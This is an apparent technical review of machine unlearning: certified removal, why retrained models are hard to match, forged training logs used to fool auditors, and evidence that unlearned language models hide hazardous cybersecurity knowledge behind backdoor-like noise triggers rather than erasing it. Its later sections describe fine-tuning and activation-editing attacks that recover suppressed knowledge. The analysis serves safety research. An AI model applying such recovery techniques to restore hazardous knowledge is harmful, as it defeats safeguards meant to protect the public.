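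Experiments with larger image classifiers suggest that missing features are a practical concern. Dolgova and colleagues removed a fifth of the training images, applied eight unlearning methods, froze each network's features and trained a new last layer to recognise flowers. The features of the network retrained without the removed images gave 90.3% accuracy, and the original network's gave 89.7%. The unlearned networks scored between 75.5% and 89.7%, and those that lacked more of the retrained network's features tended to score lower. The best of them had features almost identical to the original's, so it may have done well because it had changed so little. Nobody has yet shown how often deleting text from a language model's training data would require new features.

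### Forgetting by memorising

If ascent causes so much trouble, one might try to avoid it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, first train a copy of the model to memorise the forget set even better, while keeping its predictions on the retain set the same. They then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

θ_forget = θ_original + α(θ_original − θ_memorised)

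This form of weight subtraction trains a copy of the model to memorise the data to be forgotten, with a retain loss added during that training. It then subtracts α times the change in each weight from the original weight. If memorising raises a weight from 2.0 to 2.3 and α is 4, the new weight is 2.0 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.8.

For very small changes, task-vector negation is also gradient ascent. One descent step from the original weights gives θ_memorised = θ_original − η g_f, and putting this into θ_original − α(θ_memorised − θ_original) gives θ_original + αη g_f, an ascent step with learning rate αη. The dot-product relation therefore applies here too, and related knowledge is still at risk. Over many steps the two methods differ, because ordinary training slows down as the copy approaches perfect recall. The copy's weights settle, and α limits how far the final model can move from the original.

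On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, researchers usually test whether the unlearned model differs from a retrained one, and often count a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Ascent scored 0.014, while the new method scored 0.063 with α = 4 and lost no general performance. Raising α to 8 lowered the score to 0.032. The method therefore passes only narrowly, and it requires choosing α instead of choosing when to stop. Huang and colleagues prove that training avoids collapse, but their proof covers only the model that memorises, not the extrapolated model that a developer would use. For the extrapolation, they assume that the network is approximately linear around its original weights, which becomes less plausible as α grows.

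### Predicting the damage in advance

None of these results lets a developer take a large language model and a forget set and work out beforehand what else the model will lose. Zhao and colleagues come closest. For linear regression they derive the exact difference between the outputs of a retrained model and those of a model trained with descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set. With a single forgotten example, the difference on that example is

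ρk e / (1 − ρk)

Here e is the retrained model's error on the example and ρ is the weight given to ascent. The number k, called leverage, measures how easily the example can shift its own prediction, given how strongly the retained data constrain the weights. If k is 0.5, a ρ of 1 gives a difference equal to e, a ρ of 1.8 gives nine times e, and at 2 the formula breaks down because ascent outweighs the retained data. A similar leverage between the forgotten example and any other example gives the damage to the other example. This leverage is the earlier dot product corrected for the curvature of the retain loss, and a developer can compute it before unlearning begins.

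For deep networks, the formula is only an approximation near the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a simplified version could predict which retained examples would be disturbed most by gradient ascent with a retain loss, NPO and a variant of NPO. They used TOFU and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.26 to 0.49, where 1 would be perfect. This was well above chance, but ranking the examples by their loss or the length of their gradient worked as well. The formula's scores didn't predict how large the disturbance would be.

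A successful theory would have to predict the change for each item in a large collection: other wordings of the forgotten facts, facts about similar people, general skills, and knowledge that the retain set doesn't cover. Researchers would fix these predictions before running the update, using the original weights, the forget and retain sets, and the method with all its settings. The predictions would have to hold for the whole run, not just a single step, and get both the size and the order of the changes right. They would also have to be more accurate than the simple rankings by loss, gradient length and initial dot product.

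The researchers should test the theory on models and methods they did not use to develop it. These should include models trained on the same data in a different order, since the order may affect what an update erases. To distinguish removal from suppression, the researchers should also fine-tune the model briefly after the update and check a second set of predictions about which items return. A theory that got only the rankings right would help a developer choose what to add to the retain set. If it also got the sizes right, the developer could use it to decide whether to run the update.

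## Whether a retrained model can be matched, and whether anyone could check

A developer who can't predict what an update will erase may still be able to prove that the resulting model is close to a retrained one. Such proofs exist for simple models and very small neural networks. Developers usually apply updates that take little compute to language models, and for these a recent theorem rules out such proofs, at least in a simplified setting. Even a developer who did match the retrained model would have trouble convincing anyone else of it.

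### What a certificate promises

Certified unlearning comes with a proved bound on how far the resulting model can be from the reference model. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) set out an early version. Its guarantee is modelled on differential privacy, which limits how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one person's data.

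The guarantee compares probabilities. For every set S of possible models, it requires

Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference model is in S] + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much likelier any feature of the weights can be in one model than in the other. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 for an ε of 0.1, 2.7 for an ε of 1, and 22,000 for an ε of 10. The number δ (delta) is roughly the probability that this limit fails, so it should be tiny.

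Suppose δ is zero and someone initially thinks a model is equally likely to have unlearned an example or never trained on it. If ε is 1, inspecting the weights can make them at most 73% sure of either answer. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 52%.

This standard is stricter than requiring similar weights. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight differs from zero only if a particular example was in the training data. An update that shrinks this weight to 0.001 brings the model very close to one retrained without the example, but anyone who notices that the weight isn't zero knows that the model was trained on it.

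### Removal with a Newton step

Guo and colleagues' own method works for linear classifiers. A penalty on large weights makes the loss bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and training finds that point. Taking an example away moves the lowest point, and the method estimates its new position with one Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient:

w_new = w + H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the removed example's loss at the current weights, including its share of the penalty. The Hessian H describes the curvature of the loss on the remaining data in a table with one entry for every pair of weights.

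Suppose a model has one weight and no penalty, and training minimises the sum of the squared distances from that weight to 1, 2 and 6. The trained weight is their average, 3. To forget the 6, the method computes g = 2 × (3 − 6) = −6 and H = 2 + 2 = 4, which gives a new weight of 3 − 6/4 = 1.5. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives the same value.

The step is exact for squared errors, but in logistic regression the curvature changes along the way, so the step misses the new lowest point slightly. The direction of the miss could reveal something about the removed example, so Guo and colleagues hide it by adding a random tilt to the loss before training. Their procedure adds up how large the misses could be and retrains the model when the total passes a limit. With ε at 1 and δ at 0.0001, that limit is about 23% of the tilt's standard deviation.

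They tried this on a film-review classifier that used features from an existing language model. Removal took 0.07 seconds and retraining took 61.5 seconds. A classifier for photographs of scenes could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but its accuracy was 83.3% instead of 88.6%. One step may be too imprecise when a model has as many weights as training examples. In that setting, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that making the problem 100 times larger reduces the error about 10-fold after one step and 1,000-fold after two.

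Language models break nearly all of the method's assumptions:

- The loss of a neural network has many low points, so there is no single place for the step to aim at.
- The bound applies to a model at the lowest point of its loss, but developers stop training a language model well before it reaches one.
- The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, and inverting it would take around 5 × 10²⁹ operations.
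- The developer has to add the random tilt before training, which is too late for existing models.
- Computing H requires all the retained data.

These problems did not arise for the film-review classifier because Guo and colleagues certified removal only for its last layer. They treated the language model underneath as trained on public data that nobody would ask to delete, but requests to unlearn something from a language model concern that underlying model.

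### Certificates for neural networks

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a convex loss. Its main method first scales the weights down if their norm exceeds a limit C₀. It then fine-tunes on the retained data, capping the norm of each gradient and adding random noise to every weight at each step. These limits bound how far apart two runs can be, and the noise masks the remaining difference. Once the calculated guarantee reaches the desired ε and δ, ordinary fine-tuning restores the model's performance.

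The difficulty is the amount of noise. In the simplest version, which adds it all at once, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of

σ = C₀ × √(8 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to each weight is 9.7 times C₀, or almost ten times the norm of the whole weight vector. The norm of the total noise is about 1,400 times that of the weight vector for a model with 20,000 weights, and about 870,000 times for one with 8 billion. Spreading the noise over many steps reduces the amount needed, but Koloskova and colleagues still expect the method to be hard to scale to very large models.

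The experiments used networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, each made to forget a random tenth of its training images. With unlearning, the larger network took 10 passes through the data to reach 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 18 for retraining. Reaching 50% took 23 passes with unlearning and 30 with retraining. In another test, a small network was trained on top of a frozen image recogniser, ResNet-18, and removal was certified only for the small network. On a harder set with 100 classes, this approach reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

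It is unclear how much of the reduction in training comes from the original model. The formulas for the noise do not depend on how many examples the model must forget or how much they matter. The same guarantee therefore holds for any two starting models under the length limit, even if one is untrained. This also limits how much retained knowledge can survive. In one run, each noisy step halved the existing weights, leaving about a billionth of their original values after 30 steps. Accuracy fell almost to zero and then recovered quickly. Koloskova and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that useful information survived. But adding all the noise at once also led to 40% accuracy in 12 passes, compared with 18 for retraining, even though that noise is about 1,400 times as long as the original weight vector. Part of the advantage may come from a well-chosen random starting point.

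The certificate also compares the unlearned model with an unusual reference, a model trained without the forget set and then put through the same noisy procedure. The two models can be indistinguishable even if the noise ruins both. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) tries to reduce the damage by adding noise to different parts of the weights in turn.

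This problem is much smaller for methods that assume a single optimum. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026), the amount of computation grows only logarithmically with the number of weights and the strictness of the guarantee. Further steps can bring the model as close to the optimum as necessary, so a little noise is enough to hide the remaining difference. The method still needs repeated passes over the retained data.

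Another possibility is to certify only a model's outputs, which *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes as more tractable for complex models. That might suit a company that offers only chat access.

### Two models with the same data and different histories

Developers of language models mostly use local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set, or add a retain loss that covers a small part of the other data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Jiatong Yu, Yinghui He, Anirudh Goyal and Sanjeev Arora argue that local unlearning can't reliably match a retrained model if the original model was trained in stages. Language models are usually trained this way, first on general text, then on instructions, then perhaps on mathematics or examples of safe behaviour.

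The theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. Two models train on the same two datasets, A and B, in opposite order. In each stage, a penalty keeps the weights near their values from the end of the previous stage, so the order affects their final values.

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each training stage moves it halfway to that stage's target, which is 1 for A and 1.4 for B. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.5 and then 0.95. Training on B and then A takes it to 0.7 and then 0.85. The two final models differ by 0.1. If both must now forget B, they have the same reference, a model trained on A alone, whose weight is 0.5.

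Gradient ascent pushes each weight away from 1.4. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step increases the distance by 10%. Both models are moving away from the same target, so subtracting one weight from the other cancels the target out, and the gap grows by 10% a step as well:

gap after t steps = 0.1 × 1.1^t

After 50 steps the weights are roughly −51 and −63, a gap of about 11.7, so the two models can't both be close to the same reference.

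With many weights, the gap is a list of numbers Δ, and t steps of ascent turn the initial gap Δ₀ into

Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX

Here X holds the k forget examples, η is the learning rate, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. Ascent enlarges the part of the gap that lies in directions spanned by the forget examples and leaves the rest unchanged. Yu and colleagues prove that, for data drawn from continuous distributions, the gap has such a part with probability one. The average squared difference between the two models' predictions then eventually grows at least as fast as (1 + ρ)^(2t), where ρ is a positive number that depends on M and the initial gap.

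The exponential growth matters less than it may seem, because enough pure ascent wrecks any model and a developer would stop much sooner. In the example, the model that learned B first passes the reference value of 0.5 after about five steps, and the one that learned B last passes it after about seven. A developer who knew the order could stop each at the right time, but one who always took five steps would get 0.51 from the first model and 0.68 from the second. Six steps would bring both within about 0.1 of the reference, so early stopping can still give a rough match. The theorem guarantees failure only after enough steps, so experiments would have to show whether language models diverge sooner.

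### The order effect in language models

Yu and colleagues used five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals, which were the forget set, came first, second, third or last, while the other three datasets kept the same order. Leaving out the refusals always gives the same training, so all four versions of a model have the same reference.

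Each version then went through one pass of unlearning, about 35 steps, with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the starting model. That made 60 unlearned models. The outcome depended heavily on the order, as these results for gradient ascent show:

| Position of the refusals in training | Fall in log-probability of refusals, Llama 8B | Change in mathematics accuracy, Qwen 14B |
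|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | +5.9 points |
| Second | 7.2 | −7.5 points |
| Third | 8.2 | −22.5 points |
| Last | 2.9 | +0.7 points |

The change in mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 points in the 13-billion-parameter Llama and by 57 points in the smallest Qwen model.

Models usually forgot the refusals most slowly when they had learned them last, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. It appeared in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The two exceptions were SimNPO on the Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues mention only the smaller model in the paper's text, but in their results for the larger one, log-probability fell by 0.99 when the refusals came last and by only 0.24 when they came first.

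The one-weight example suggests a cause. The model that learned B last fits B better, so its gradient is smaller and it takes longer to move away. But how well a model fits the forget set isn't the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues also found versions of Llama that gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning and still diverged within a few steps.

The training order also affected how far forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on three replies to each of 40 unsafe questions: a refusal and two wordings of a compliant answer. They then used gradient ascent on one of the two wordings. In four of the six possible training orders, only that wording became less likely. Both wordings became less likely in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first.

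These experiments show that the versions diverge, but not how far each is from a retrained model, because none of them included one. Most of the results come from single runs. Yu and colleagues repeated the work on the smallest Qwen model with four random seeds and found that the results for each order varied little across seeds at first, but more as unlearning continued. Some of the later divergence is therefore due to chance, but the early differences between orders are probably real.

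### What the theorem leaves open

Yu and colleagues conclude that, for a model trained in stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: using only forget-set gradients, working without the training history, and matching the retrained model. The proof covers only gradient ascent in linear regression, and the experiments test only local methods. The result does not cover methods that prepare during training, come with certificates, or use retained data, including any method with a retain loss. Yu and colleagues doubt that methods with a retain loss scale, because difficult cases may require a large share of the retained data.

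The Newton step shows that a method can avoid depending on the order of the training examples. It uses the curvature of the loss on the retained data, and this bowl-shaped loss has the same lowest point whatever the order. Certificates are harder to use when training happens in stages. In ordinary training, good performance and certified unlearning usually go together, but *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) extends certificates to models that learn one task after another and finds that good performance on earlier tasks then conflicts with certified unlearning.

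It may also be unclear which retrained model to match. If two developers train on the retained stages in different orders, retraining will give them different models. A difference between their unlearned models therefore doesn't prove that unlearning failed, and each unlearned model should be compared with a reference trained in the same order.

### Why weights can't prove deletion

Even if a company does match the retrained model, a person who asked for deletion has only the company's word for it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting the weights can't show whether the data was deleted, because the same weights can arise with or without it. In the earlier example, training on 1, 2 and 6 gave a weight of 3, but training on 2 and 4 gives the same weight. A developer asked to delete the 6 could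 leave the weight unchanged and claim to have trained on 2 and 4.

An auditor who knew that the remaining data were 1 and 2 would expect a weight of 1.5 and catch the lie. This check is much weaker for a large network, because the same data can produce many different sets of weights. The auditor might therefore ask for a training log, which records the weights at each step and the batch of examples used to update them, and then rerun some of the steps.

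Thudi and colleagues show how to forge such a log. For every step that used the deleted example, the developer looks for a batch without it that has almost the same average gradient. The developer then records that batch in the log instead and leaves the weights unchanged. Large batches make this easier because their average gradients differ less. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, a random search through batches of 1,000 images reproduced individual steps with an error of about one millionth. The error stayed below one ten-thousandth even when all the substitutes came from a pool of 1,000 images.

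Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) reply in *The Measure of Deception* that forgery should be detectable in principle. They consider all possible examples whose gradient matches a given one to within a tolerance t, and prove that the volume they occupy shrinks at least as fast as

t^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values that describe an example and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the example hardly changes its gradient. If d − r is 20, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the volume by a factor of ten billion. A successful substitute would then have to be very unusual data, which a statistical test might detect.

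A forger doesn't pick examples at random, though, and Thudi and colleagues' substitute batches consisted of ordinary images from the same dataset. A more promising check is to compare the error in each step with the rounding differences an honest developer would get by repeating the step on other hardware. Dixit and colleagues cite an earlier study in which forged batches typically produced larger errors than benign sources of randomness did. That is good evidence that the check can detect the known forgeries, but a better search might find substitute batches with smaller errors.

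Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can define unlearning by a model's weights. This is a fair objection to judging a single model by its distance from a retrained one, but it is less damaging to certified unlearning, where ε and δ describe the range of models that a procedure would produce over many runs. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that certified unlearning still lacks evidence that the developer ran the certified procedure.

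### Auditing the process

An audit would start with a procedure known to remove an example's influence if the developer carries it out correctly, such as retraining or SISA. The developer would then have to prove that it did so. Thudi and colleagues suggest using verifiable computation, in which a computer produces a proof that it ran a particular program on particular data.

A developer could still run the correct program on substitute batches, so the auditor would also need records of where the data came from and some control over how the program selects batches, such as choosing the random seed that fixes their order. Few users have the resources for such checks, so Thudi and colleagues propose that a regulator make them on users' behalf. Even an audit that establishes how a developer made its new model can't show that the developer destroyed every copy of the old one.

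Statistical audits are less demanding but can only expose failures. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses a membership test to find a lower bound on a method's ε. If δ is zero and the test flags 90% of unlearned models as trained on the deleted example, but only 3% of reference models, then ε must be at least ln(0.90/0.03), or about 3.4. Certified methods had very small lower bounds, while methods without certificates regularly had bounds in the tens or higher, far too large for any useful guarantee. A small lower bound doesn't prove that a method works, because a better test might find a larger one.

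### Making the target workable

For retrain equivalence to be a workable target, a method has to reach it from any training history and use much less compute than retraining. Researchers could test this with language models small enough to retrain. They would train each model on the same stages in several orders, unlearn the same data from every version, and compare each result with reference models retrained in the same order without that data, using several random seeds. An unlearned model would pass if it were no further from its references than they are from one another, both in its answers and in how fast it relearns the forgotten data.

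The methods should be allowed to use retained data, saved copies of the model and a record of the training order, since the impossibility result doesn't apply to methods that use them. Researchers would then repeat the test on larger models and measure how much retained data each method needs to pass. If a small, fixed amount is enough at every size, developers of large models could realistically aim for retrain equivalence. If the amount grows in proportion to the training data, unlearning will save little compute over retraining, and developers who want to delete data without using that much compute will have to prepare for it before they train.

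## Whether present methods remove knowledge or hide it

Few large models have a counterpart retrained without the material to be forgotten, so researchers use other tests to check whether an unlearned model still holds that material. Some train the unlearned model on part of the material and see whether the rest comes back. Others look for the knowledge inside the network. Results from both approaches suggest that most present methods hide knowledge rather than remove it.

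### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger introduced the retraining test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They split the facts the model was meant to forget into two groups, fine-tune the unlearned model on the first, and test it on the second. The second group can't be inferred from the first, so if the model now answers those questions much better than chance, the unlearned model's weights must still have contained the answers.

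A toy model shows how facts that nobody retaught can return. Let the strength of the model's answer about fact i be g × kᵢ, where kᵢ is a weight that serves only that fact and g is a weight that all the facts share. Before unlearning, every weight is 1. One method might lower the shared weight to 0.1, and another might lower each specific weight to 0.1. In both cases every answer falls to 0.1, and the outputs are identical. Gradient descent on the first fact alone, in small steps until its answer is back at 1, then gives very different results:

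| What unlearning changed | All answers after unlearning | First fact after retraining | Other facts after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weight lowered to 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Specific weights lowered to 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Specific weights lowered to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight in the product, so in the first row the shared weight starts with a gradient ten times as large as the specific weight's. Retraining therefore mostly repairs the shared weight, which every fact depends on. The essay *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* gives much the same explanation for real networks: the structure behind a suppressed ability is still there, and reconnecting it takes a smaller change than building a new one.

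The test depends on the first group containing no clues to the second. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the work, describes how Deeb and Roger ensured this. In one dataset, no subject appeared in both groups. They also removed WMDP questions that repeated a fact or tested a skill, since practising a skill on some questions could help with others. Another dataset paired random names with random years of birth, so learning that one invented person was born in 1961 gives no information about when another was born.

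The tests covered gradient ascent, RMU and training on incorrect facts. With every method, the attack recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning on facts learned in pretraining. This result applies to unlearning that left the model's other abilities largely intact. A harsher update might remove more knowledge, but it would also make the model worse.

The 88% is a share of the original model's accuracy, which includes lucky guesses, so it overstates how much knowledge was recovered. If the original model answered 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly, recovering 88% of that accuracy means scoring 52.8%. Guessing alone would score 25%, which is already 42% of the original accuracy. Measured above chance, the model has regained 27.8 of its original 35 points, or 79%. Most of the knowledge had survived even on this stricter count, and in 2024 that was the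 clearest evidence that the standard methods were suppressing it.

Deeb and Roger also compared these facts with ones they had added by fine-tuning, and found that the added facts could be easier to remove. Researchers who teach a model invented facts and then make it forget them may therefore overestimate how well a method works on ordinary knowledge. It isn't clear whether the added facts are easier to remove because they are artificial or because the model learned them late. In the post's comment thread, a reader suggested testing this by scattering invented facts through the pretraining text, and the reply was that both probably contribute.

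### Inside 23 unlearned models

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks inside the network, which the retraining test does not do. The study, published on November 23 as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, examined public models that other groups had already put through unlearning, to find out how each kind of method lowers the score and whether the facts remain. It covered 23 models and the 1,987 multiple-choice questions in WMDP's cybersecurity section, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026).

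Evaluators usually give this test by showing the model the four options and asking for a letter. Measured this way, the unlearned models' accuracy had fallen towards chance, while their general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

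The two measurements can disagree because choosing a letter takes extra steps. The model has to read all the options, decide which is right and match it to A, B, C or D, and a disturbance at any of these steps spoils the result. Ranking the answers by probability also detects much weaker traces of knowledge. If the four answers have log-probabilities of −12, −15, −16 and −18, the first is 20 times as likely as the second, but the model would produce it only about six times in a million, so someone chatting with the model would probably never see it.

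That makes the ranking a good test for leftover information but a poor test of danger. Infobae points out that the study did not test whether any of these models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and that it did not cover Anthropic's commercial systems.

The count of 14 also lacks a comparison with a model retrained without cybersecurity text. Such a model might score above the 25% expected by chance on four options, because the test uses only questions the original model got right, and some of these may be easy to guess from the wording. Ranking the correct answer first on more than half of the questions is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than a comparison with chance suggests, and the changes inside the models are more informative than the count.

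### Two ways of hiding an answer

A neuron in these networks computes one number for each token, called its activation. It multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the model's running representation of the text:

h_new = h + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_n v_n

The activations a change with the text, unlike the lists v. Shone and Dunlap could therefore compare what made each neuron fire and what it then contributed, before and after unlearning.

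The methods that scored best on the standard test worked like a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger. Here the trigger was cybersecurity text. After unlearning, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times as strongly on such text but still fired weakly on other text. Their output was noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer.

Noise can hide an answer without removing it. Suppose a representation has two numbers, (0.2, 0.9), and the second carries the answer. Later layers rescale their input to length 1, which makes the second number 0.98. If noisy neurons add 8 to the first number, the representation becomes (8.2, 0.9), and rescaling shrinks the second number to 0.11. The answer is still present, but it is a small part of what the later layers receive. Subtracting everything along the noisy direction before rescaling makes it large again.

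Models treated with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR seemed to compute the correct answer in their middle layers and then suppress it near the end. These methods damaged the models' processing of all kinds of text. According to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an account on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, they amplified neurons that were already active on everything, by 3 to 50 times in most cases and by hundreds of times with TAR.

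Shone and Dunlap then returned selected neurons to their state before unlearning. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, and in some models restoring just a few dozen put lost answers back in first place. Restoring neurons chosen at random had almost no effect.

Restored neurons come from the original model, but they are unlikely to bring the facts back with them. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get one fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, between 44 and 273 for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. A few dozen neurons could therefore hardly store the answers to hundreds of questions, though they could easily hold a switch that disrupts all those answers.

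Another experiment avoids the objection almost entirely. Unlearning had shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. Shone and Dunlap removed this direction from the activations of models unlearned with K-FADE and with the CUT method described earlier. The share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. This step only removes information, and one direction shared by all the questions can't contain a separate answer to each, so the answers must have come from the rest of the network.

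It also suggests that more than 14 of the models still hold the knowledge. If those percentages use the same measure as the count of 14, a model at 32% or 47% is among the nine that seemed to have forgotten, and removing a single direction brings it far above the halfway mark. The nine can't be treated as successes until somebody has tried similar repairs on all of them.

The evidence is strongest for the methods on which Shone and Dunlap carried out these repairs. In late suppression, the answer appears in the middle layers and then vanishes, which is good evidence that the model still computes it. If a remaining model shows no visible trace of the knowledge and no repair succeeded, the knowledge may be gone, or it may be somewhere they didn't look. They write that most of the methods "appear to" hide hazardous knowledge, and that caution seems about right.

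### Why the best scores may reward hiding

WMDP provides a collection of cybersecurity text for unlearning methods to remove (the forget set), then tests the model on the subject in general. Many of the answers may not be in that text. A method that removed only what the model had learned from the forget set would leave those answers intact, and the model's score would stay high. To bring the score down to chance, a method has to affect facts outside the forget set. An easy way to do that is to train the model to recognise the topic and disrupt whatever follows.

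According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap similarly conclude that a method that really erased dangerous information might do badly on today's tests, partly because that information is connected to other subjects and erasing it would lower the scores that are supposed to stay high. In the companion post, they show that one neuron helps Llama-3.1-8B produce the word "John" both when a question asks who wrote one of the Gospels and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Deleting that neuron to remove a fact about hacking could also damage a fact about the Bible.

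They doubt that a trained model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that was missing from the forget set, and suggest separating such knowledge during training instead. That is reasonable on present evidence, though results from 23 models can't rule out a better method later.

A topic detector also misses questions that don't look like the topic. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports from a controlled study that rewording questions can expose supposedly forgotten information, and such misses may be one reason why.

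### Methods designed to last

Rathi and Radford, reviewing the field in January 2026, wrote that current unlearning fails against a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Several groups have tried to make unlearning withstand such fine-tuning.

TAR trains a model to resist simulated fine-tuning attacks. Shone and Dunlap found that models treated with TAR still seemed to compute the answers halfway through the network, which suggests that TAR makes the suppression harder to undo but doesn't remove the knowledge. That resistance may still be useful, but it lasts only until someone finds an attack that the training didn't simulate.

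JensUn, a method from 2025, changes the loss. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. If the developer wants the model to give a particular substitute token, and the model currently gives it probability p, the loss is

ln 2 − ½[(1 + p) ln(1 + p) − p ln p]

This loss is 0.69 when p is 0 and falls to 0 when p is 1. Gradient ascent has no such end point. The push on the substitute token's score is also small when p is near 0 or 1. It rises from 0.0035 when p is 0.001 to 0.14 when p is 0.5, then falls back to 0.0035 when p is 0.99. This makes the model less likely to collapse, so the developer can train for longer.

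But the loss depends only on the output, so in the toy model, lowering the shared weight would satisfy it just as well as erasing every fact. The JensUn paper reports strong resistance to further training on harmless data, a milder test than Deeb and Roger's, where the attacker has some of the forgotten facts. Yin and colleagues' margin loss has the same limitation. It pushes the correct answer further below competing answers and makes it slower to return, but doesn't determine where in the network the change happens.

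Work on minor components tries to control this. A model's internal representations of different texts are largely similar, with only a small part of each specific to its subject. Suppose the representation of a forgotten fact is (1, 0.1) and that of ordinary text is (1, 0), and a layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. An ordinary gradient update that lowers the output for the forgotten fact by 1 changes the weights by about (−0.99, −0.10), which also lowers the output for ordinary text by 0.99. Further training on ordinary text repairs this by raising the first weight again, which restores 99% of the forgotten fact's lost output even though this training doesn't include the fact.

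An update to only the second number would change the weights by (0, −10). It would have the same effect on the fact and none on ordinary text, so training on ordinary text couldn't undo it. But the change is ten times as large, and in a real network the minor components may also carry rare but useful knowledge. An attacker who trains on related facts may change those components too. This approach should therefore work best against accidental relearning, and a fair test would use Deeb and Roger's second group of facts.

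Distillation, which trains one network to copy another's outputs, has the best evidence of removing knowledge rather than hiding it. A fresh network never had the hidden structure, so later training can't reconnect it. In Lee and colleagues' language and arithmetic experiments, the strongest version of distillation relearned as slowly as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. Such a model is a much more demanding baseline than another unlearning method, though the models tested were small.

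A commenter on their forum post argues that this is in effect filtering. In the commenter's view, RMU amounts to a rule that the model should produce noise when text looks harmful and otherwise behave normally. A student copying such a model gets useful training on everything except the text that the teacher flags. The teacher therefore acts as a classifier, and the main saving is that the developer doesn't have to run a separate one. The commenter suspects that there are more efficient ways to save that computation.

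Shone and Dunlap's later finding supports this reading, since what they found inside the best-scoring models closely resembles the detector the commenter described. It also shows that distillation could fail when the teacher doesn't recognise a hazardous passage, because the teacher then passes on what it knows and the student learns it properly. The perfectly filtered baseline doesn't have this problem. Distillation may therefore be less durable on a subject like virology than on arithmetic, where the unwanted problems are easy to recognise.

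Copying noise may itself add protection, because the student learns to predict hazardous text badly instead of merely not learning it. The commenter thought this effect could be used separately. Glarou and Jaggi's later experiments with suppression during training were consistent with this idea.

AE Studio, which helped develop GRAM's removable modules, notes that they also held up against fine-tuning, but a developer has to build them in during training. Among methods that start from a finished model, only distillation has comparable evidence behind it, and it avoids the problem by largely building a new model.

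### Hidden knowledge and new learning

Defenders of the usual methods can rightly reply that no method prevents a model from relearning facts if an attacker trains it on them enough. But this doesn't explain why facts the attacker never supplied also return, or why removing a direction from the activations, with no training at all, improves a model's answers.

The reply has more force when the two groups of facts share clues, or when retraining simply makes a model better at multiple-choice tests. The way to allow for this is to give the same retraining to a reference model that never learned any of the facts. If O, R and U are the scores of the original, reference and unlearned models on the second group of facts, all after the same retraining, the share of the knowledge that was hidden is roughly

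(U − R) / (O − R)

With scores of 60% for the original model, 35% for the reference and 55% for the unlearned model, the share is (55 − 35)/(60 − 35), or 80%. The reference scores ten points above chance because of what it learned in the retraining. If the unlearned model also scored 35%, the share would be zero and the test would have revealed no hidden knowledge.

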